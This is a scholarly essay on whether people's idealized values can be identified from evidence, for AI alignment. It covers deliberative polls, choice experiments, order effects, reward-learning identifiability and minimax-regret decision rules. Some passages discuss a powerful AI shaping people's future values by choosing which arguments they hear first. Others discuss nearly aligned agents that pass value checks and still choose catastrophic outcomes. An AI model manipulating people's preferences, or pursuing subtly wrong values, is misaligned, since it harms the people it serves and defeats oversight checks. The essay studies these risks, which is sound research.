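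Klingefjord and colleagues also found that people whose first answers were very ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. They take this as a sign that the interview reached the values behind the ideology. But the result would be the same if people tend to accept any sympathetic description of themselves. The stories raise a similar doubt, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and they admit that the method is open to the model's biases. The arrows would be more convincing if participants also read stories with the changes reversed and said that the people in them had not become wiser.

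In later work, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that no method of asking is neutral. An interviewer has infinitely many possible comparisons to ask about and needs a theory of what values are to choose among them. To find out whether a person values integrity, we might ask if she would keep a promise under pressure, but we would think of that question only if we already knew what integrity involved. Edelman and colleagues want to represent values with more structure than a ranking or a piece of text, so that an AI can tell values apart from addictions, fads and social pressure. This would make the normative assumptions easier to inspect, but we would still need an argument for where to draw that line, and unlimited interviews would not provide one.

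### Do language models already know what people value?

People have written a lot about what they value, and companies train language models on much of it. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and that anyone could consult its judgments. He concluded that specifying human values for an AI was easier than Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested.

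Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting it to want the right things. Another critic argued that a short program could also consult human values by phoning a random stranger, and nobody would call that a solution. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

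Most of this argument is about how to give an AI the right motives, which is a separate problem from identification. Barnett's position is convincing as a claim about predicting people's judgments, and much more capable models have appeared since. But he is looking for a function that matches the judgments of ordinary people. He interprets CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for idealizing everyone's values, as something to hope for in an ideal world, not as the minimum needed to avoid disaster. So he could be entirely right even if no language model can predict what people would value on reflection.

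Let $m(x,c)$ be the probability that a person in circumstances $c$ would approve of $x$. Even unlimited text could at best identify $m$ for the circumstances in which people write. Idealized values depend on $m(x,c^*)$, where $c^*$ is the circumstance of having completed the specified reflection. A language model will estimate $m(x,c^*)$ if asked, but two models could make identical predictions about everything people write now and still disagree on that estimate. We could not tell which was right from more text of the same kind.

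For example, suppose we trained a model only on the writings of a society in which nearly everyone approved of slavery. It might predict their judgments perfectly. If we asked it what these people would think after long reflection, its answer might be that they would still approve, or that they would come to agree with the few who objected. Both answers would fit the majority's judgments.

The writings of the few who objected might help, because people sometimes explain in text how they changed their minds, which their choices rarely show. Given enough of these accounts, a model could learn which facts and arguments tend to persuade which people, and predict the first steps of an idealization. Predicting the results of longer reflection than people have written about would require assuming that the later steps resemble the earlier ones.

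## Do people who have reflected show what others would want after reflection?

Some people have thought about a question for much longer than others, and researchers can pay people to spend a weekend thinking about one. If most of those who have reflected want the same thing, an observer might conclude that everyone else would want it too after the same reflection. Doctors reason this way when they give a drug to some patients and infer from the results how it would affect others.

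Here reflection is the treatment, and a person's idealized values are the outcome of completing it. Nobody has completed the kind of reflection that Yudkowsky or Smith describes, so the evidence comes from people who have done only a little. To use that evidence, an observer has to know whether other people would respond in the same way to the same amount of reflection, and what effect far more reflection would have.

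### Would other people respond in the same way?

Suppose a share $r$ of a population has reached some level of reflection, such as ten hours of reading and discussion, and a share $m$ of those people favor an option. The rest of the population, a share $1-r$, might all oppose it once they reached the same level, or might all favor it. If everyone reached that level, the share in favor would therefore satisfy

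$$mr\;\le\;\text{share in favor}\;\le\;mr+1-r.$$

If 30 percent of people have reflected ($r=0.3$) and 60 percent of them endorse a value ($m=0.6$), the share of the whole population that would endorse it after reflection lies between 18 and 88 percent. This is Manski's bound for surveys with missing answers, with people who haven't reflected treated as nonrespondents. If nobody has reached the level of reflection in question, $r=0$ and the bound runs from 0 to 100 percent at any sample size.

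As in the survey, the range narrows if we assume that the others would end up within 10 points of those who have reflected. Here it narrows to 53 to 67 percent, and assuming no difference gives 60 percent.

In the 1990s the political scientists Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus made an assumption of the strong kind to estimate what a fully informed American public would think. They used surveys of people's political opinions and knowledge to work out how opinion varied with knowledge among people with similar social characteristics. They then calculated what each group would think if all its members knew as much as the best informed. Goldin and Reck's matching of similar employees works in much the same way.

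Another political scientist, Matthew Levendusky, later objected that well-informed people differ from others in ways that these calculations leave out, so the method tends to attribute differences to information when they have other causes. Suppose 30 percent of a group is well informed, and 60 percent of the informed members and 40 percent of the uninformed members favor a policy. The simulation predicts that 60 percent of the group would favor the policy if everyone were informed. But perhaps the informed members got both their knowledge and their opinion from growing up in families that talked about politics at dinner. Informing the others might then change nothing, and the correct figure would be $0.3\times60+0.7\times40=46$ percent, even though the survey answers would be the same.

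Random selection is a much better remedy. If researchers pick people by lottery, get all of them to reflect for ten hours, and find that 60 percent then favor the policy, they can infer that about 60 percent of the whole population would favor it after the same reflection. This works even though $r$ is tiny, because chance alone determines who reflects. The remedy weakens if people refuse to take part. If only 30 percent of those picked participate and 60 percent of the participants favor the policy, the bound without further assumptions is 18 to 88 percent again.

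### A long weekend in Dallas

The closest thing to such an experiment on political questions is the *deliberative poll*, which is meant to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas from a Thursday afternoon to a Sunday in September 2019. The participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before the event and again at the end, they confidentially rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Another 844 voters who did not take part answered essentially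 the same questions at about the same times.

The parties were far apart on 26 of the proposals. These are the average ratings for six of them:

| Proposal | Republicans, before | Republicans, after | Democrats, before | Democrats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.30 | 2.39 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 | 6.11 | 8.74 | 9.25 |
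| Give more visas to low-skilled workers where industries need them | 4.52 | 6.38 | 7.28 | 8.17 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.7 | 4.54 | 8.9 | 9.06 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 2.96 | 8.1 | 7.94 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 4.61 | 4.58 | 6.35 | 6.49 |

Some of these changes are very large for three days, particularly those among Republicans on immigration. The voters who stayed at home changed their views little, so events in the news cannot explain the changes. On other subjects, such as capital gains, the weekend made almost no difference.

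How much these results tell us about someone who was not in Dallas depends first on whether she resembles the participants. The organizers recruited a sample designed to be representative, but attending was voluntary. Even if the participants were typical, the results describe groups better than individuals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, so at least 31 of every 65 supporters, or 48 percent, changed their minds. A typical Republican supporter who stayed home would thus have had at least a 48 percent chance of dropping her support if she had gone. An AI trying to act on her idealized values would need to know whether she would have been one of those who did.

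It is also unclear which part of the weekend changed people's opinions. Fishkin and colleagues mention earlier deliberative polls in which some people received only the information, and those people changed their opinions little or not at all. If the same held in Dallas, most Republicans would still favor admitting fewer refugees after receiving only the facts, but most would no longer favor it after also talking with Democrats. On many accounts, a person's idealized values are what she would want if she were "better informed", but that phrase doesn't specify which of these procedures to use.

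Other kinds of conversation might even have pushed the parties apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people move toward the extremes when they hear mostly one side of an argument and compare themselves with like-minded friends. The organizers in Dallas tried to prevent this by balancing the reading, training the moderators to hide their own views and keeping the final ratings confidential. These precautions are sensible, and most people would probably endorse them as features of good reflection, but they are still choices about the procedure that affect which views people reach.

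People can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. A Republican who learned in Dallas how officials screen refugees might stop wanting to reduce the number admitted, while caring about security as much as before. Another might have changed her mind because talking to a former refugee made her care more about refugees. We cannot tell these cases apart from the ratings. But if the information about screening turned out to be wrong, only the first Republican would have reason to go back to her old opinion.

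According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site that published a lesson on the experiment, participants' more moderate attitudes also did not last. They ultimately went back to their old views, although they became more active in civic life. Perhaps the group setting had swayed them that weekend and their usual opinions returned once they could think alone, in which case the later ratings are closer to their idealized values. Or perhaps they forgot the arguments and went back to hearing one side, in which case the ratings from Sunday afternoon are closer. A record of their opinions over time fits both explanations.

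Researchers can repeat the short-run result. Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports many significant moves toward agreement in a later poll in the same series, about elections and democratic reform. This makes it more likely that the same kind of weekend would affect other people similarly, but it doesn't help to decide whether the weekend or the following year brought the participants closer to what they would want after much longer reflection.

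### Are inconsistent choices mistakes?

A weekend of discussion changes many things at once, whereas experiments on gambling only show people that their choices conflict with a principle and let them choose again.

Suppose one of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn from a hat, and a person can choose between two sets of prizes. Under the safe option, every ticket pays \$1 million. Under the risky one, tickets 1 to 10 pay \$5 million, ticket 11 pays nothing and tickets 12 to 100 pay \$1 million. Many people choose the safe option. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and the first 11 pay what they did before, many of the same people switch to the risky option. This violates the *sure-thing principle*, which holds that tickets that pay the same under both options should not affect the choice between them.

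The principle belongs to Savage's theory of rational choice. In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented Savage with choices of this kind, and Savage broke his own principle. He later reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Allais thought that breaking the principle could be reasonable, because a cautious person may value certainty and the second pair of options offers none.

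Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They showed each subject an argument against her choice and let her choose again. Violations of the principle remained common. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that the study had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical choices, but add that economists have since confirmed the finding to modern standards.

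One such repetition had 147 subjects, who chose between gambles for real money. At first, 41 percent of them broke the principle. They then read an argument for obeying it, and 53 percent of them switched to obeying it. The other subjects read an argument for Allais's position, and 38 percent of them switched to breaking the principle. At the end, 41 percent of all the subjects were breaking it, though many of them had obeyed it at first. So what many of the subjects would want after hearing an argument depends on which argument they hear.

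Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know whether people regard such violations as mistakes. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, first decided whether to let each of several rules make a choice for them. Under one rule, *transitivity*, anyone who picks A over B and B over C gets A when the choice is between A and C. About 85 percent of subjects accepted each of the six standard rules. Only about 10 percent accepted rules that required the opposite, such as giving C to someone who picks A over B and B over C, so the subjects were not simply agreeing to everything.

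Subjects then made 33 choices between gambles. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had rejected it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects each conflict between a rule and their choices, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict alone in 37 percent. The remaining cases were mixtures. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that subjects changed to fit the rule as mistakes by the subjects' own standards.

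The bound from the start of this section applies here too. Subjects resolved about 60 percent of the conflicts, favoring the rule in about 78 percent of those. If they kept these decisions and resolved the other 40 percent, the final share in favor of the rule could be anywhere from 47 to 87 percent.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the design had made the rules look too good. They left out the absurd opposite rules, because almost anything looks attractive beside them. They also laid out the gambles so that people could see a reason to break a rule, as in this example:

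| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of paying €30. The first has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 percent, so a rule against taking worse odds favors the first. But in the last column, someone who chose the first gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid her €30. If she expects to regret that bitterly, she may prefer the second. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, 42 percent of 90 subjects preferred the second.

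Subjects could then revise all their choices related to a rule, including choices that had not broken it. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly interpret, about 70 percent were intentional, meaning that the subject kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it at the end. About 30 percent were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest nearly the opposite, but the percentages are not directly comparable because Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never accepted the rule.

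In *Reconsidering mistakes*, a third team (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the original experiment and repeated part of it with 451 people. They conclude that people want to follow all six rules but see violations as mistakes for only two. One is transitivity, and the other is that removing an option nobody picked should not change the choice. They suggest that the other four rules may be too complicated for people to recognize violations. If so, a person who leaves her choice unchanged may not have rejected the rule.

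Testing more subjects would not resolve the disagreement between Nielsen and Rehbeck's study and the one by Herweg and colleagues, because the two studies gave people different things to think about. Someone who looks at the gambles side by side learns that she might regret her choice. An economist will want reflection to include this information if he thinks regret is a good reason for choosing, but will prefer the design that leaves it out if he thinks regret is a distraction.

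### Does more thinking remove the effects of order?

The order in which people consider things can matter as much as what they consider. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, a post about AI and human values, gives an example from 1950. In a survey of Americans, 36 percent agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States. That share was 73 percent when respondents were first asked whether American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union. If the earlier question made nobody less willing to accept communist journalists, 36 percent would have agreed in either order, 27 percent would have disagreed in either order, and 37 percent would have given an answer that depended on the order.

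Professional philosophers spend years thinking about moral questions and looking for inconsistencies, so they are a good test of whether reflection would free people from such accidents. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of moral puzzles affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

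They then looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path. A third version, Drop, uses a trapdoor instead of a shove.

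When Switch came first, 24 percent of respondents gave Switch and Push the same moral rating. When Push came first, 45 percent did. Philosophers were no less affected by order than other people, and those who were familiar with the problem, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected than those who did not. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same was 26 percent in one order and 56 percent in the other. (There were only 99 of them, so the effect on specialists may not really be larger than on other philosophers.)

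Half of the respondents were also told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each story, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first story, compared with 49 for the others. The extra thought made them less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the others), but it did not reduce the effect of which story came first.

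Wording had an even larger effect. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 79 percent of philosophers chose the risky program when they read the results in terms of deaths, but only 32 percent did when they read the same results in terms of lives saved. The figures for other participants were 83 and 43 percent.

These results count strongly against the idea that a little reflection is enough, and they make it harder to assume that a lot would be. A lot might still be enough, though. A minute and a half is not long, and the philosophers were not randomly assigned to years of study, so people who are unusually sensitive to order might have been more likely to go into philosophy. There is also some evidence that general principles are steadier than judgments about cases. The order of the stories did not detectably change how many philosophers thought it worse to kill someone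 as a means of saving others than as a side effect (59 percent in one order and 62 percent in the other). But whether they had read Push or Drop did affect their opinion of a different principle, about harming people face to face. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they still lean towards thinking that enough expertise would help, but have found no evidence of it yet. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, other studies have since confirmed that philosophers are subject to order effects.

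*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* concludes that we should study the procedure by which philosophers update their opinions, rather than the final result it might converge to. This is more practical because we can observe philosophers changing their minds but not the end of that process. But the procedure's results depend on what happens along the way, so we would still have to decide which result to act on.

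The post also warns that if accidents determine people's future values, a powerful AI could determine those values by arranging the accidents. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make a related argument about present systems. They collect research from psychology and economics suggesting that people often form preferences when asked about them, and conclude that designers should limit how AI systems influence people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. An AI could provide evidence that nobody has now by guiding people through hundreds of hours of reflection, far more than any weekend event, but it would also be choosing which argument each person heard first.

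Researchers could test how much order matters by having the AI present the same material in random orders to different people and measuring how much the groups disagree after 1, 10 and 100 hours. If the disagreement steadily shrank, order would seem to matter less the longer people thought. If it persisted or grew, we would have good reason to doubt that reflection leads people to the same conclusions. The researchers would still have to choose the material, and could learn nothing about the effect of arguments they left out.

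### Beyond the longest reflection anyone has done

Suppose such an experiment went perfectly. Everyone takes part, order makes no difference, and researchers record the share of people who favor a policy at every moment during 20 hours of reflection. They want to know what the share would be after unlimited reflection. Here are two possible curves:

| Hours of reflection | Share in favor, curve A | Share in favor, curve B |
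|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 64% | 64% |
| 20 | 68% | 68% |
| 40 | 70% | 60% |
| 80 | 71% | 40% |
| No limit | 72% | 20% |

The curves are identical for the first 20 hours, including between the times in the table. On curve A, a large majority ends up in favor of the policy, and on curve B, a large majority ends up against it. Testing a billion people for 20 hours each would not help to choose between them. (A mathematician could rule one of them out by assuming that the true curve is *analytic*, a property that makes any short stretch of a curve determine all the rest. But nothing known about people supports this assumption, and the tiniest error in measurement could ruin the prediction.)

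Curve A looks more natural because it goes on as it began, and economists and psychologists would usually choose it. That choice is an assumption about how reflection works. Several assumptions are available, and they differ a lot in what they imply about the final share:

| Assumption | Final share in favor | What would refute it within 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | Nothing |
| Opinion eventually settles down | 0–100% | Nothing |
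| More reflection never reduces support | 68–100% | Any fall in support |
| Each doubling of the hours moves support at most 0.9 times as far as the last | 32–100% | A doubling that moves support further |
| Each doubling moves support at most half as far as the last | 64–72% | A doubling that moves support further |

*Convergence* is the assumption that opinion eventually settles down. It is perhaps the assumption people most often have in mind when they talk about idealized values. By itself it adds nothing to the data, because curves A and B both converge, and the assumption doesn't limit where opinion will settle or how long that will take.

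It becomes useful together with a limit on the speed of change. Let $f(h)$ be the share in favor after $h$ hours, and suppose that each doubling of the hours changes it by at most $\rho$ times as much as the previous doubling did, where $\rho$ is less than 1. If the researchers stop at $H$ hours, the changes still to come add up to at most $\rho+\rho^2+\rho^3+\dots$ times the last one they saw, so

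$$|f(\infty)-f(H)|\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,|f(H)-f(H/2)|.$$

Support rose by 8 points in the first 10 hours and by 4 points in the next 10, reaching 68 percent. If each change is at most $\rho$ times the one before it, then with $\rho=0.5$ the final share is within 4 points of 68 percent, while with $\rho=0.9$ it could be up to 36 points away. The first 20 hours fit both values of $\rho$, because the second rise was exactly half the first.

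*Monotonicity*, the assumption that more reflection never reduces support, gives a wide range but settles whether there would be a majority. The results of America in One Room make it harder to believe, because participants' opinions moved one way over a weekend and later moved back. This is not a clean counterexample, since participants presumably reflected much less after they went home. It would be even harder to defend the assumption that no individual who comes to favor an option through reflection will later turn against it, given how many people in the gambling experiments changed their minds in each direction.

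Researchers can test assumptions like these by using early data to predict later results they already have. With only the first 10 hours of data and $\rho=0.5$, they would predict support of between 60 and 68 percent at 20 hours. The actual figure was 68 percent, so the assumption barely passes. If it kept passing for many questions and many groups of people, and as experiments grew from 20 hours to 200, researchers would have good reason to rely on it for 400 hours, but much weaker reason to rely on it for the centuries of learning and growth that some proposals involve.

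How far an assumption lets us extrapolate depends on why opinions were changing. If people were working through a fixed set of facts, their opinions should change less as they run out of new facts, and a curve like A is plausible. But people who keep thinking also come up with new ideas. On curve B, they might spend the first 20 hours learning the standard arguments and then, after another day, notice an objection to a premise that all the arguments share. An experiment that stopped at 20 hours could not show that they would later find this objection.

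## When is an unidentified target still good enough to act on?

Nobody can tell curve A from curve B after 20 hours of reflection, but a city council may still have to act on what people would want in the end. Suppose those two curves are the only possibilities, and final support for a policy is 72 percent on one and 20 percent on the other. The council will try the policy for a year if at least 15 percent of people would finally favor it, and make it permanent if more than half would. It should run the trial whichever curve is correct. Whether it should make the policy permanent depends on which curve is correct, because final support exceeds half on only one of them.

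Skalse and colleagues use the term *ambiguity tolerance* for how much uncertainty about values a decision can stand. Data are good enough for a decision if every reward function that fits them leads to the same choice. A slightly weaker condition will also do. Let $\mathcal I$ be the identified set and $A^*(R)$ the actions that are best under the reward function $R$. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if at least one action is best under all of them:

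$$\bigcap_{R\in\mathcal I}A^*(R)\neq\varnothing.$$

By this standard, the observer of Ruth and Jane knows enough to make their monthly choices for them, since both should join the rota and stay on it. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study are good enough if the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment that produced the data. But that result concerns current values. In the gym example, correcting the woman's impatience made exercise the right choice under one explanation of her behavior and the wrong choice under the other.

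### Rewards that do not transfer

Even without any idealization, the environment has to stay the same. The food-bank volunteer comes home tired from 60 percent of her shifts, and her behavior shows that a shift is worth 5 to her on average. Suppose the work gets harder and she now comes home tired 90 percent of the time. All the rows below fit what she did before:

| Shift after which she is rested | Shift after which she is tired | Average at 60 percent tired | Average at 90 percent tired |
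|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 35 | −15 | 5 | −10 |
| −25 | 25 | 5 | 20 |

We could extend the table to give any number we like in the last column. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Take any reward function $R_1$, any old and new transitions $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and any function $L$ that assigns a number to each state and action. Then some other reward function $R_2$ gives every action the same average reward as $R_1$ under the old transitions, so it fits the same behavior, and also satisfies

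$$\sum_{s'}\tau_2(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')=L(s,a)$$

for every state and action whose transitions have changed. The proof is short. The old average gives one equation for the rewards of an action's possible results, and the new average gives another. Because the probabilities differ, the two equations always have a solution.

The theorem applies to even the smallest change in the transitions, but only because it puts no limit on the size of the rewards. A modest assumption about their size can make small changes safe, though it helps less as the changes get larger. For example, if the chance of coming home tired rose from 60 to 61 percent, the average could be −10 only if the two kinds of shift differed in value by 1,500. If we assume they differ by at most 10, the new average must lie between 4.9 and 5.1. If the chance rose to 90 percent, the same assumption would only place the average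 between 2 and 8.

As Skalse and colleagues point out, the theorem also depends on letting rewards vary with the state an action leads to. If the volunteer's reward depended only on her present state and what she did, a shift would be worth 5 however often it tired her. But people do most things for their results, so we would rarely want to assume that the results don't matter to them.

This is a serious problem for idealized values, because we mostly want them for unfamiliar situations. In familiar ones, a helper can usually ask people what they want or do what has worked before. Skalse and colleagues note that if a new environment contains states that nobody could reach in the old one, the rewards learned for those states will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Correcting a false belief raises the same difficulty. If the volunteer believed that 60 percent of shifts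 would tire her when the true figure was 90, her choices would reflect the 60. To work out what she would choose if she knew the truth, we would need to know which row is correct.

### Choosing when the candidates disagree

When no action is best under every candidate, a helper needs a rule for choosing. Manski sees such rules as a way to decide without first accepting one of several theories that fit the evidence equally well. He contrasts this with the common advice to accept the simplest theory, and says he knows of no work in the philosophy of science on whether following that advice leads to good decisions.

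Suppose the volunteer asks a friend to pick her a food bank job that she would be glad to have after long reflection. The friend has narrowed the volunteer's idealized values to two candidates. She would care only about helping or only about company.

| Job | Value if helping matters | Value if company matters | Average at 60–40 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making deliveries alone | 20 | 0 | **12** | 0 | 6 |
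| Sorting food in a small crew | 15 | 4 | 10.6 | 4 | **5** |
| Serving lunch with friends | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 14 |

If the friend is 60 percent confident that helping is what matters and maximizes the average, she picks deliveries. If she chooses the job with the best worst case, a rule known as *maximin*, she picks lunch. Under *minimax regret*, she compares each job with the best job under the same candidate and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Deliveries fall short of lunch by 6 if company matters, and lunch falls short of deliveries by 14 if helping matters. Sorting never falls short by more than 5, so she picks sorting.

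Averaging is the natural choice for someone with good reasons for her probabilities. The friend would pick deliveries if she were more than 44 percent confident in helping, lunch if she were less than 18 percent confident, and sorting in between. But as with the rival explanations of Sam's cake, more data of the same kind will never change her confidence, so her initial opinion determines her choice.

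Maximin needs no probabilities, but it can be extremely cautious. It ranks lunch above sorting because lunch is better by 2 if company matters, even though lunch is worse by 9 if helping matters.

Minimax regret seems the most sensible of the three in this example, but oddly, losing an option the friend was not going to take can change what she should choose. If the food bank stops serving lunch, the best available job for someone who wants company is sorting, at 4. The largest regret is then 4 for deliveries and 5 for sorting, so under this rule she should switch from sorting to deliveries.

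She can also hedge by mixing jobs. If the volunteer spends a third of her shifts on deliveries and the rest on sorting, the largest regret falls to about 3.3, the lowest possible with any mixture.

Another weakness of all three rules is that they compare numbers across the two candidates. If company would matter three times as much to the volunteer as the table assumes, the numbers in that column become 0, 12 and 18, and every rule picks sorting. Many kinds of data don't determine the scale of a person's values, and even someone who knew exactly how she would rank the jobs under each candidate could not fill in the table. The friend has to assume how much would be at stake for her in each case.

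Minimax regret can also give strange advice about evidence. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the economist Jörg Stoye's rule for deciding whether to adopt a policy after a study. The study's estimate may have both chance error and systematic error, and the systematic error has a known limit. Under this rule, if that limit is small compared with the chance error, the planner should adopt the policy whenever the estimate is favorable. If the limit is larger, she should adopt the policy with a probability that depends on the estimate. If it is very large, she should ignore the study and toss a fair coin.

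Minimax regret may not select a single rule. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) cites a proof that once the systematic error could exceed about 1.25 standard errors, infinitely many rules are equally good by this criterion. As a study grows, its standard error shrinks toward zero, so any fixed systematic error eventually passes this threshold. Identification problems assume unlimited data by definition, so minimax regret may not resolve them.

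### What robust methods guarantee

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test used by Skalse and colleagues is all or nothing. Suppose one candidate gives three actions the values 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The candidates disagree about which action is best, so the data fail the test, but the first action is never more than 0.1 worse than the best one. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an equal mixture of the first two actions would be better still. This seems to be a slip, because that mixture loses 0.5 if the first candidate is correct. The best mixture takes the second action one time in eleven and never loses more than about 0.09.)

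One proposal is to choose the option whose largest possible loss over the identified set is smallest. When the task is to choose a policy, this is called minimax regret. If the identified set contains the true reward function, the true loss can't exceed this maximum. The proposal also suggests using the maximum to judge whether the data are good enough for the task. If the maximum is too large, the helper should look for other data or accept a weaker guarantee.

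Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the simpler task of estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest answers that fit the feedback and reports the midpoint. In their demonstration, Alice drives on a three-lane road and likes driving over balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The algorithm uses six pieces of feedback from her to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The feedback allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports 0.2 and guarantees that this is within 0.82 of the truth. A method that picked any reward function that fits the feedback could only guarantee an answer within 1.64.

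The guarantee is correct but not very informative. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show whether Alice prefers right or left. With more samples of the same feedback, the algorithm gets as close as we like to the 0.82 guarantee but not below it. For a person like Sam, whose planner is unknown, the identified set includes both his values and their opposites, and the guarantee is no better than the half-maximal regret bound.

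Another approach grades reward functions instead of accepting or rejecting them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, score a reward function by the regret of the person's own observed behavior if that function were hers. A score of zero means that her behavior is optimal under it. Suppose someone who always chooses well picks a muffin over a cake and a soup:

| Proposed reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
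|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers cake | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Slightly prefers soup | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cares only for cake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two are nearly right about the muffin and the third is badly wrong, but a strict test would reject all three. With high probability, their algorithm estimates the score of any proposed reward function to within a chosen margin. In environments with a suitable linear structure, the amount of data it needs doesn't grow with the number of states, whereas estimating the whole identified set can require observing the person's behavior at least once in every state.

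A good score doesn't guarantee that acting on a reward function is safe. A helper who used the first row would serve cake, which would be worth 0 if the second row were true. A reward function that assigns everything the same value gets a perfect score of zero for any behavior. The score is therefore better for ruling reward functions out than for choosing among those that remain.

The score may also be unidentified. Lazzati and colleagues describe a person who always takes the same one of two actions, in an environment that the observer cannot explore. The other action might lead somewhere worth 1, which would make her behavior 1 short of optimal, or somewhere worth 0, which would make it optimal. The observer cannot learn which is true, however long they watch, because nobody ever takes the other action. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst scores that the data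 allow. Similarly, the results of reflecting are unobserved for someone who has never reflected in the specified way.

### Nearly correct values can still be disastrous

A designer might hope to avoid these calculations by finding a value function that is almost right. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues work out when this could be catastrophic in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They imagine researchers who check that an agent's values are close to human values and then let it optimize the world. They call the agent's values catastrophic if the human value of the result always falls to the lowest possible level as the agent becomes more powerful.

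In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes and will choose the fourth. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, catastrophic values can pass any check that allows even one disagreement. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9999 percent of them and still choose the worst. If people consider $m$ outcomes perfect (and do not divide all outcomes into just two grades), an agent with catastrophic values must disagree with them about at least $m+1$ outcomes, because it must also be wrong about all the perfect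 ones. Where outcomes vary continuously, catastrophic values can pass any check that allows some error, however small, because the agent's values need only have a very narrow spike at the worst outcome.

How bad an "almost right" agent's choice can be depends on whether its errors are all small or just rare. If the agent's value for *every* outcome is within $\varepsilon$ of the human value, the outcome it ranks highest is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best, so with errors of 0.05 everywhere, it is at most 0.1 worse. Cross and colleagues' check gives a weaker guarantee because it limits how often the agent is wrong, but not how badly. Data about familiar situations usually support only this weaker kind of guarantee, since they contain little information about rare or new outcomes.

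Minimax regret doesn't automatically prevent the crash either. Suppose a helper has the agent's list and knows only that at most one entry is wrong and that all values lie between 0 and 1. If the last entry is wrong, letting the trains crash could produce a regret of 0.9. If the first is wrong, sending both straight could produce a regret of 1. Among the four settings, the crash has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. We can see what is wrong with this only because we already know that people don't want trains to crash.

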